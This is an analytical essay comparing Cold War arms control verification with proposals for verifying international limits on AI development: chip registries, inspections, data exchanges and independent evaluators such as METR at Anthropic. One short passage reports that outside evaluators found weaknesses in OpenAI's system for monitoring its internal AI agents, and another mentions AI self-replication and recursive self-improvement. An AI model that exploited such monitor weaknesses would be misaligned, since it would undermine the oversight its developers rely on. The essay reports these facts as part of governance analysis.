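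The table supposes that A's own intelligence would catch 30 percent of attempts, and that B loses whatever A gains from the leaked information.

| Gain to A for each 10 points of extra detection | Detection A needs | Most that B can safely allow | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 100% | yes |
| 0.1 | 57% | 71% | yes |
| 0.2 | 61% | 51% | no |

In the last row, any inspection thorough enough to satisfy A would expose B too much. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Because of it, a country that is complying may still refuse inspectors, so refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

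In the model, A can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain but would not change their results qualitatively. The added difficulty could be large. If a complying B set off a false alarm in 1 percent of periods, and any alarm ended the agreement for good, A would need to detect 68 percent of cheating instead of 54 percent in the example without inspections. With false alarms in 4 percent of periods, even perfect detection would not sustain the agreement. Suspending the agreement temporarily after an alarm would do less harm than ending it, but the model does not include that option.

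### Iraq's inspections

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had to verify that Saddam Hussein's government had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. American intelligence agencies could not confirm the suspension on their own. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterward, until Saddam's son-in-law defected.

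Thorough inspections could have settled the question, but they could also have helped Saddam's enemies overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The Iraqi office that hid weapons work also protected Saddam personally, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a weapons programme. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

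Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of forbidden weapons. In 2002 US agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. The agencies knew that Iraq was good at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them, just as empty sites had not reassured believers in the missile gap.

Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about inspections is plausible, but the one about the war is less certain, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might not have stopped when inspectors cleared him.

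### Warships and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. They could monitor shipbuilding with spies and newspapers because a battleship is huge and takes years to build. They would have needed inspectors in factories and barracks to check aircraft or soldiers. The Allies had supervised Germany this closely after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought it had worked.

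Britain would not accept the same treatment. The secret it most wanted to protect was its weakness, rather than a hidden weapon. In 1932 its navy warned that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Britain had also promised to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little the promise was worth.

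The negotiations over the INF Treaty show how better-designed inspections can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept such visits itself. It later proposed intrusive inspections at only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting real secrets.

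That last point is awkward for the theory because Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials wrote and said. Officials may use the risk of spying as an excuse to refuse inspections they dislike for other reasons.

### Technologies that are hard to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. It depends on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and on how widely the technology is used. If the uses look alike, monitors need closer access. If armed forces and businesses use the technology everywhere, that access reveals more about their unrelated activities. The paper classifies 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time.

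| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with few information problems | warships: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | anti-satellite weapons: repeated talks, no agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell, which includes anti-satellite technology, a "dead zone". A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. American and Soviet negotiators failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, partly because the United States thought inspections would reveal too much about its other uses of space. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone, and it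 has serious verification problems.

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but could limit them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe stress that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and space flights, but by the end of the decade it was putting missiles in underground silos. Both changes probably helped, but they happened too close together for anyone to separate their effects with confidence.

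Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be everywhere. They suggest that states limit harmful behaviour instead of capabilities, although a state could then respond only after the harm was done. Their forecast is about controls on military AI, whereas a cap on all large training runs would not require inspectors to tell military runs from civilian ones. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman note that a 1930s ban on making any motor vehicles would have been easier for spies to check but would have sacrificed the vehicles' civilian benefits. An AI cap would also sacrifice civilian benefits, and inspectors would still be working in buildings full of other secrets.

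### Why political upheaval can help

Governments sometimes agree to inspections even when they deeply distrust each other. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) examines about 225 arms control agreements made since 1713 and argues that political upheaval in a rival country makes new ones more likely. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat sees little point in a treaty. If a change of leader lowers that estimate to 60 percent, the government may decide that a treaty with strict monitoring is worth the risk, a choice Vaynman calls "risking".

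Upheaval can also push friendlier states to "hedge". A government that was confident its rival would hold back may not have needed a written agreement. Once it is less sure, it may want one with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

The INF Treaty is one of Vaynman's examples. American officials were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and the Soviets could see Reagan weakened by scandal and a lost election. But the treaty also fits Kydd's explanation, because Gorbachev's rise gave Americans evidence of better intentions as well as more uncertainty. If Vaynman is right, a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could create an opportunity for a strictly monitored AI agreement, which the two governments could use only if the monitoring tools were ready.

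### Proposals for verifying AI limits

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking the AI work a country declares and checking for undeclared work at known or hidden sites. A country that cheats needs to defeat only the weakest check. The table covers five common proposals and draws mainly on their report and on Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates 20 hardware mechanisms.

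| Method | What it can prove | What it may leak | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | where declared chips are and who owns them | locations that an enemy could attack | partly in use for export controls |
| On-chip mechanisms | how much computing a chip has done, and on which programs | little if they work, but a hidden flaw could expose models | some security features exist; reliable metering is years away |
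| Data centre inspection | how many chips a site has, and whether they are switched off | a site's layout, customers and security | could start now if governments allowed access |
| Workload checks | whether a declared job ran as described | models, code and data, unless sealed machines do the checking | works with honest operators, unproven against cheats |
| Interviews | whether staff know of hidden or falsely declared work | unpublished methods, and the names of people a spy agency might recruit | could start now, but effectiveness is unknown |

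#### Chip registries

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia said that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). The US chip industry's association had called the tracking rules in a proposed law "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who supports the bill said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

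This system could be a technical starting point for a registry, but it serves only one side. China would be unlikely to rely on an American company that reports to the US government, and a mutual agreement would also have to cover chips in the United States and those made by Huawei. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

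A registry also omits chips that nobody has declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider these chips the weakest point of any agreement. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable, but around a million chips could remain unaccounted for. New chips are easier to follow because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced processors.

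#### On-chip mechanisms

A chip that kept a secure record of its own work could give inspectors the most direct evidence. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Even the shorter schedule is more than five years, longer than the one- or two-year pause Amodei has in mind.

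Chinese officials would also have to trust chips that American companies had designed, and might suspect a hidden off switch. That suspicion would be reasonable, since the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the power to disable chips remotely if inspectors cannot verify compliance. Such a switch would help enforce an agreement, but whoever gained control of it could cripple a rival's AI industry.

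#### Data centre inspections

Counting chips by hand needs no new technology, and the number of sites may be manageable. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts. That estimate was probably too low, and many more have opened since. AI inspections would also have to be more frequent than nuclear ones, because a data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work within hours.

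The trade-off may be more severe than it was for missiles, because a spy who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, while a Soviet inspector could learn about an American missile but could not take it home. Inspectors who only count chips and read electricity meters would not need access to the weights, so negotiators could keep these inspectors away from the computers that store the weights, much as the INF sensor kept inspectors from seeing permitted missiles.

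#### Workload checks

Ansari reports that software can identify AI training from a computer cluster's power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but only when operators are not trying to disguise it. Even then, if one job in a hundred were a training run, and the software were right 95 percent of the time about training and other jobs alike, only about one flagged job in six would be training.

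*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect evidence at the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the chips inside. Inspectors would still need to check that evidence against the operator's declared work. Baker and colleagues suggest running this check on a small cluster that both sides guard, which would receive the models, code and data but release only a verdict.

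The same sealed machines could test whether a model had dangerous abilities and release only a pass or a fail. That would give some reassurance as well as proof of compliance, but only about the models a country had declared and the dangers the tests covered.

#### Interviews

Employees may know about hidden sites, false records and their leaders' plans, so interviewing them could reveal more about a rival's aims than counting its chips. The value of interviews depends on how many people share a secret. If each member of a hidden project had an independent 1 percent chance per year of revealing it, a project with 200 people would have an 87 percent chance of exposure within a year. With 20 people, the chance would be 18 percent. A government could lower the risk further by choosing loyal staff or using AI to do more of the work.

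#### The problem of falling limits

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) concludes that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they needed to do so very soon, but that most methods require years of research first. The difficulty also depends on the limit an agreement sets. Satellite images work well for finding data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. In one test, an automated search of such images found every site above that size and missed all the smaller ones. A government that disguised a larger site might also avoid detection.

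Published proposals would cap training runs at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A hidden site with 10,000 chips, running at the speed of those that trained DeepSeek V3, would pass the lowest cap in less than four days but take almost ten years to pass the highest.

Better algorithms give negotiators a reason to lower the cap. If the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, they would have to cut the cap to a ninth of its original level after two years to keep the same results out of reach. A cheat could then break it in the same time with about 1,100 hidden chips instead of 10,000, and the site's cooling equipment would look like a hospital's. If negotiators left the cap unchanged, inspectors could check it as well as before, but a rival that kept to it would become more dangerous every year.

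## Data exchanges and joint experiments between military rivals

A rival can also supply figures about its own forces. This takes no sensors or inspectors, but the other side has to decide whether to believe the figures. American leaders and their Soviet, later Russian, counterparts tried this for decades, and their experts sometimes measured each other's weapons.

### Khrushchev's troop figure

In January 1960 Khrushchev told the Soviet parliament that the armed forces had 3,623,000 members and that he planned to cut them by 1.2 million. No Soviet leader had published such a total before. The US estimate of the total was about 4.3 million.

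CIA analysts accepted the figure within a week, in *Some Implications of Khrushchev's Speech to the Supreme Soviet* (1960). They also expected Khrushchev to make the cuts, because the army looked larger than it needed to be and the Soviet economy was short of workers.

Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, ordered a full review. Garthoff recounts that the CIA pressed the US armed services to justify their parts of the old total, which they often could not do. The Air Force had focused on counting Soviet aircraft and the Navy on counting ships, and both had greatly overestimated the number of men. The Army had assumed that Soviet divisions were at 70 percent of full strength on average, but the divisions it could watch most closely, in East Germany, were unusually well manned. The review put about 100 divisions at two-thirds strength and 70 at one-third, an average of 53 percent.

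The review's total was 3,625,000, suspiciously close to the one Khrushchev had announced. According to its text, in the Office of the Historian's *Strength of the Armed Forces of the USSR*, the evidence could not establish any of the review's figures precisely. For instance, the analysts assumed that the Soviet navy had one man ashore for each man at sea. If the total was uncertain by 200,000 either way, an independent count rounded to the nearest 5,000 would have come that close to his figure only about 2 percent of the time. The analysts had probably adjusted doubtful items to fit the announcement. Their review is good evidence that the old estimate was poorly supported, but weaker evidence that the new one was exact.

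American officials did not believe everything Khrushchev said. Dulles warned that Khrushchev's remarks about submarines "could not be taken as gospel", according to Boggs's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 432d Meeting of the National Security Council*. The troop figure was easier to believe because it concerned divisions, ships and air units that American analysts were already tracking. They could check it against their files and watch for the promised cuts. By May 1961 they counted 152 divisions instead of 175, and an army about 400,000 men smaller (CIA, *DCI Briefing*, 1961). Two months later Khrushchev suspended the cuts, blaming a Western buildup over Berlin (Real Time 1960s, *Tough Talk From Khrushchev*).

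A single announcement could correct the estimate for only one date. Garthoff reports that Soviet troop strength had risen to nearly 6 million in 1952 and 1953 and then fallen to around 4 million, while American estimates had stayed between 4 and 4.5 million throughout. The troop figure also did not help US agencies estimate Soviet missiles, which they kept greatly overestimating until September 1961.

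### Agreed data in SALT and START

In the first SALT talks, the negotiators worked mainly from American figures for Soviet weapons. A Soviet general reportedly asked an American delegate not to discuss those weapons in front of the Soviet civilians, who were not supposed to know about them. Later treaties required each side to declare more about its own weapons.

| Treaty | What each side declared | Soviet or Russian total |
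|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | launchers of each kind | 2,504 launchers |
| START (1991) | also locations, technical details, and a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile | 10,271 warheads |
| New START (2010) | also the actual number of warheads on each missile | 1,474 warheads (March 2022) |

The SALT II figures probably changed few American estimates, because satellites could already photograph silos, submarines and bombers. The figures mainly settled what counted as a launcher. START's warhead total was an upper limit, since a missile could carry fewer warheads than the treaty assigned to its type.

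New START, which took effect in 2011, was the first treaty to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile, according to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026). Both sides updated their data twice a year and sent notifications in between. For example, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before certain new missiles left the factory, so that American satellites could look for them (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). The two countries exchanged more than 1,700 notifications in the first 11 months (Congressional Research Service, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*). Over ten years they exchanged more than 25,000 and carried out over 300 inspections (buzb.uz, *New START expires*).

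To check the declared warhead counts, inspectors went to a missile or submarine base at short notice. The hosts told them how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to protect their design. Each side could do this up to ten times a year.

If Russia had secretly added warheads to one missile in ten, ten missiles chosen at random would have had a 65 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it had added warheads to one missile in a hundred, the chance would have been about 10 percent. The inspections were therefore much more likely to catch a large deception than a small one, which was acceptable because a few extra warheads would hardly matter.

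The data also made ordinary changes less alarming. In 2021 they showed that Russia had over 100 more deployed warheads than a year earlier, according to Defense Daily's *Russia Added 100-Plus Warheads Under New START in Last Year*. The total changes partly because submarines enter and leave long maintenance, and the notifications helped analysts follow those movements. Without them, an analyst might have read the increase as a buildup.

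None of this covered warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, each country could nearly double its deployed force by loading as many stored warheads as its missiles and bombers could carry. Accurate data about deployed weapons could not settle worries about how quickly a rival might add more.

### Raising doubts in private

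In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private at least twice a year to discuss compliance with SALT I and the ABM Treaty. In 1973 American satellites found new Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have violated SALT I if they were for missiles. Soviet delegates said the silos were underground launch-control posts. The Americans could check this by watching the construction, and in 1977 they accepted the explanation and dropped the matter.

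The commission also dealt with a real breach. In 1976 Soviet delegates admitted that their country had missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers. They agreed to finish the work by June and to send no more replacement missile submarines on sea trials until then.

Private talks let each side explain itself before either committed to a position, but they could not make a government tell the truth. American delegates raised the Krasnoyarsk radar in the commission too, and Soviet officials kept denying the violation for years. New START had a similar body, but when the United States asked for an emergency session in March 2023, Russia refused, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025).

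The United States and China have no such commission. In 2026 their officials met quietly on the sidelines of international meetings to discuss American claims that China had resumed nuclear testing (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In the dispute over Soviet test yields, American analysts needed Soviet explosions of known size to correct their formula. They got one on 14 September 1988, when American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan. Soviet scientists had measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August. By agreement, both explosions were between 100 and 150 kilotons.

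The Americans used their own equipment, so they did not have to trust a Soviet reading. They ran an electrical cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed and shortened the cable, and they calculated the yield from how fast it shortened. Both sides also recorded the explosions on distant seismometers and could compare the two results. A cable so close to a bomb might also pick up details of its design, which is an example of the transparency-security trade-off. The 1990 treaty protocol provided for devices to keep the cable from picking up those details.

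If seismic estimates were accurate to a factor of two, a single test of known yield would determine the correction only to within a factor of two. Each government had therefore also given the other the yields of five past tests. If it had reported those yields honestly, the six known tests together would narrow the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.3.

A government that wanted to cheat would have had a reason to understate the other five yields, because American analysts would then have applied too large a correction to later Soviet tests and judged them smaller than they were. The explosion that the Americans had measured themselves provided a rough check on this. With errors of that size, it would have exposed the five yields only if they were wrong by a factor of more than about two. Errors for tests at a single site were probably smaller, which would have made the check better.

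The CIA had changed its method two years before the experiment, so the experiment did not overturn the American estimates by itself. American scientists from a private group had also set up seismometers near the Soviet test site in 1986, although they had to switch them off during nuclear tests. The official experiment gave both governments direct measurements and a procedure they could write into the treaty, which the Senate approved in 1990 by 98 votes to 0.

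### Open Skies

In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union open their territory to each other's reconnaissance aircraft. Khrushchev rejected the idea as spying. The Open Skies Treaty took effect only in 2002. Its members, which eventually numbered 34 countries, had made more than 1,500 flights by 2020.

A country gave 72 hours' notice of a flight, and officials from the host country could inspect the aircraft and travel on it. Any member could get copies of the photographs. This made it very hard for either side to fake the evidence, and a government could show the pictures to allies or the public without revealing what its satellites could do. The photographs were sharp enough to distinguish a tank from a lorry, but they could not show what was inside buildings, and three days' notice gave the host time to move some equipment.

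Perkovich's *No Losers* includes Open Skies among the treaties that made East-West rivalry more predictable. This was probably truest for countries without good satellites of their own. American satellites already took sharper pictures than the treaty flights did, and there is no well-known case of a flight overturning a major American estimate. The United States left the treaty in 2020, complaining, among other things, that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad. Russia left in 2021.

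### False declarations

From 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchanged yearly reports on their laboratories. The Soviet Union left its massive weapons programme out of its reports. No member had the right to inspect another's laboratories, so the reports could reassure only those who already trusted the Soviet government.

Soviet officials also falsely blamed contaminated meat for an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented a detailed version of this story in the United States. Outsiders could not check it, but Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had helped to discredit the yellow rain charge, found it plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson's team went to Sverdlovsk and found that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory.

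North Korea's 1992 declaration about its plutonium was specific enough for international inspectors to disprove. The government said it had separated a small amount once, in 1990. Separated plutonium slowly produces another element, americium, so the ratio between the two shows when the separation happened. The inspectors' samples pointed to several occasions, but did not show how much plutonium North Korea had. When the inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

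### Better data or better relations

Critics of arms control used to say that rivals can agree on it only when they get on well enough not to need it. Perkovich replies that arms restraint and good relations reinforce each other.

The history supports both views. The US government revised its estimate of Soviet troops without a treaty, and issued the new figure two days after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2. The private talks about the unfamiliar silos also resolved a specific doubt while the Cold War continued. But the two governments planned the Joint Verification Experiment as part of the thaw under Gorbachev, and Soviet leaders accepted the detailed exchanges of START and Open Skies only after relations had greatly improved. Those exchanges therefore did not create all the trust that surrounded them.

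Better evidence of an exchange's value comes from what happened when it stopped, because the United States lost Russian data and inspections but kept its satellites.

### The end of New START

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but Russia refused, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. In February 2023 Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, though it promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States then stopped sending its own data and notifications.

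Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Six months earlier, Russia had declared 1,474, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Because the count was so close to the limit and a change of 75 warheads was ordinary, American analysts could soon no longer tell whether Russia was within the limit.

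In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but it had high confidence that Russia had not done so on a large scale. It did not find that Russia's conduct threatened US national security. The Federation of American Scientists notes that these judgments came from satellites and other intelligence. The general in charge of American nuclear forces had exaggerated in 2010 when he warned that without the treaty the United States would have "no insight" into what Russia was doing. The lost data mattered most for detecting small violations, which were also the least dangerous.

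The damage may grow as the last reliable count gets older. The Federation of American Scientists expects both countries to plan more for the worst case, which is plausible but still a forecast.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. The United States gave no formal answer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump wanted a new treaty instead, and Schneider's *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026) defended the decision not to extend the old one. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) blamed the treaty's troubles on American missile defences and hostility towards Russia. A few days after the treaty expired, Russian officials said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian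 Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards new limits, so any Russian or American restraint still depends on a promise that the other side can check only from outside.

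## Information sharing and joint assessment for AI

The United States and China have only begun to set up exchanges on AI like those Washington and Moscow used for nuclear weapons. Some American companies give outside evaluators far more information than either government gives the other.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but they issued no joint statement. A year later, the two countries began a series of trade negotiations. The eighth round, in September 2026, included the first AI dialogue of those negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That month the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each side warn the other of AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls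 were not part of the discussion.

At a summit in Washington a few days later, the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to talk again in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their statements on AI were nearly identical, except that the White House referred to "SI incidents" and the Chinese government to "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Most researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI that surpasses people, so the two governments could disagree about which incidents call for a warning.

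On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the US-China AI talks were partly meant to prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). He said they would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government appears to have published any results from the November round. Nothing they have announced would help either side judge how fast the other's AI is advancing.

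### Experts and government institutes

The closest thing to a shared assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 100 experts worked on the first edition, which appeared in January 2025, and 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of its advisory panel. A second edition followed in February 2026. Because the report summarises published research, it can help governments agree on what the public evidence supports, but it can't reveal what a company has built and not released.

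Senior Western and Chinese scientists have also met unofficially since 2023, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in 2024, participants agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Such meetings can correct the belief that nobody in the other country worries about losing control of AI. They are weaker evidence about what the other government will do, because the scientists don't decide its policy.

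Government AI institutes have tested models together since late 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out a joint method on Meta's Llama 3.1. Britain and the United States have jointly tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, but the United States and China have not announced a joint test of any model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has unusually deep access to Anthropic. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it might help malicious people and some, such as compute and training information, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would study this material and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as they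 could share.

Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, have also worked inside OpenAI. They spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

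These evaluators do publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up research. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. They worked only from the company's internal risk report, whereas Anthropic had much more to protect when METR examined its research data.

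### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR published the results on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, Bot Mutiny reports. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

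The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

The range of possible speed-ups affects estimates of the capability gap. Over six months, a Chinese company that had not sped up would fall further behind Anthropic. Measured in progress at the old pace, the gap would grow by 1.8 months if Anthropic's speed-up were 1.3, by six months if it were 2, and by a year if it were 3. Chinese companies also use AI in their research, so the gap is probably growing more slowly than this.

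Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the argument against a speedup in AI progress fails once unreleased models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos. METR therefore corrected an error that analysts abroad could easily have made. The correction was alarming, and Mowshowitz writes that it led many people to expect advanced AI sooner.

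According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. This information would have helped a rival judge how long the acceleration might last, but it might also have shown the rival how to catch up.

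METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions might cost METR access in future. These disclosures help readers decide how far to trust METR, but they can't replace the missing evidence.

METR used its access to private documents to check what Anthropic had told the public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would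 have been more informative.

The difference mattered because a factor of two is part of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a revised securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

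In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thinks outsiders may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should see enough evidence to judge the scientific questions for themselves. The Anthropic assessment fell well short of that standard. The Chinese government would have a further reason for doubt, since it might not trust an American evaluator's word.

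A government could see more of the evidence than the public does. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena all of it, which would help American officials. But a classified briefing in Washington would do little to reassure the Chinese government.

### Six ways to share more

Rivals could exchange information in several ways that correct different errors. The table compares six proposals. The last is Stafford and Trager's pact between a leader and a laggard, in which the laggard holds back.

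| Proposal | Error it could correct | How a cheat could fake it | What it leaks | Could it reveal a close race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of compute and training data | overestimating a rival's capacity | leave out sites, or label training as customer service | business plans and total capacity | only roughly |
| Notice of large training runs | mistaking a permitted run for a secret one | hide a run or split it up | when the next model is due | yes, if both sides announce similar runs |
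| Agreed capability tests | misjudging unreleased models | submit a weak model | a model's strengths and weaknesses | yes, directly |
| Jointly staffed panel | reading the same evidence in opposite ways | show the panel only selected work | research methods and staff names | yes, unless its reports leave out the gap |
| Incident hotline | mistaking an accident for an attack | stay silent, or call an attack an accident | software flaws | rarely |
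| Sharing discoveries with a laggard | none directly; it makes holding back more attractive | take the discoveries and keep racing in secret | the discoveries themselves | yes, because both sides must know the gap |

A declaration of total compute is most useful for ruling out very large projects. A training run as large as Grok 4's would occupy the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example for about half a year. DeepSeek V3's final training run would use 0.3 percent of the site's yearly chip-hours, which would be easy to hide in the accounts.

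Companies are likely to resist even this. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Governments could reveal less by exchanging broad ranges, such as "between 100,000 and 200,000 chips". Companies would find it harder to exchange such data privately with each other. Cotra writes that they have tried to share safety evidence and found it very difficult, partly for legal reasons.

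Advance notice of large training runs would give rivals time to ask questions. With 30 days' notice of a 90-day run, a rival would have four months before the model was finished. It could also use that time to start a run of its own. But a large run without notice would be a clear breach, as would an unregistered site.

A joint panel would need few people. METR's assessment took about half a person-year, so repeating it four times a year at nine leading companies would require about 20 people. Access would be much harder to arrange. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from a report by an American nonprofit, and it would surely be more cautious with Chinese officials. As a compromise, Chinese members could write the questions and American members could look for the answers inside American companies, with the roles reversed in China. This would leak less information, but each side would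 have to trust the other's investigators.

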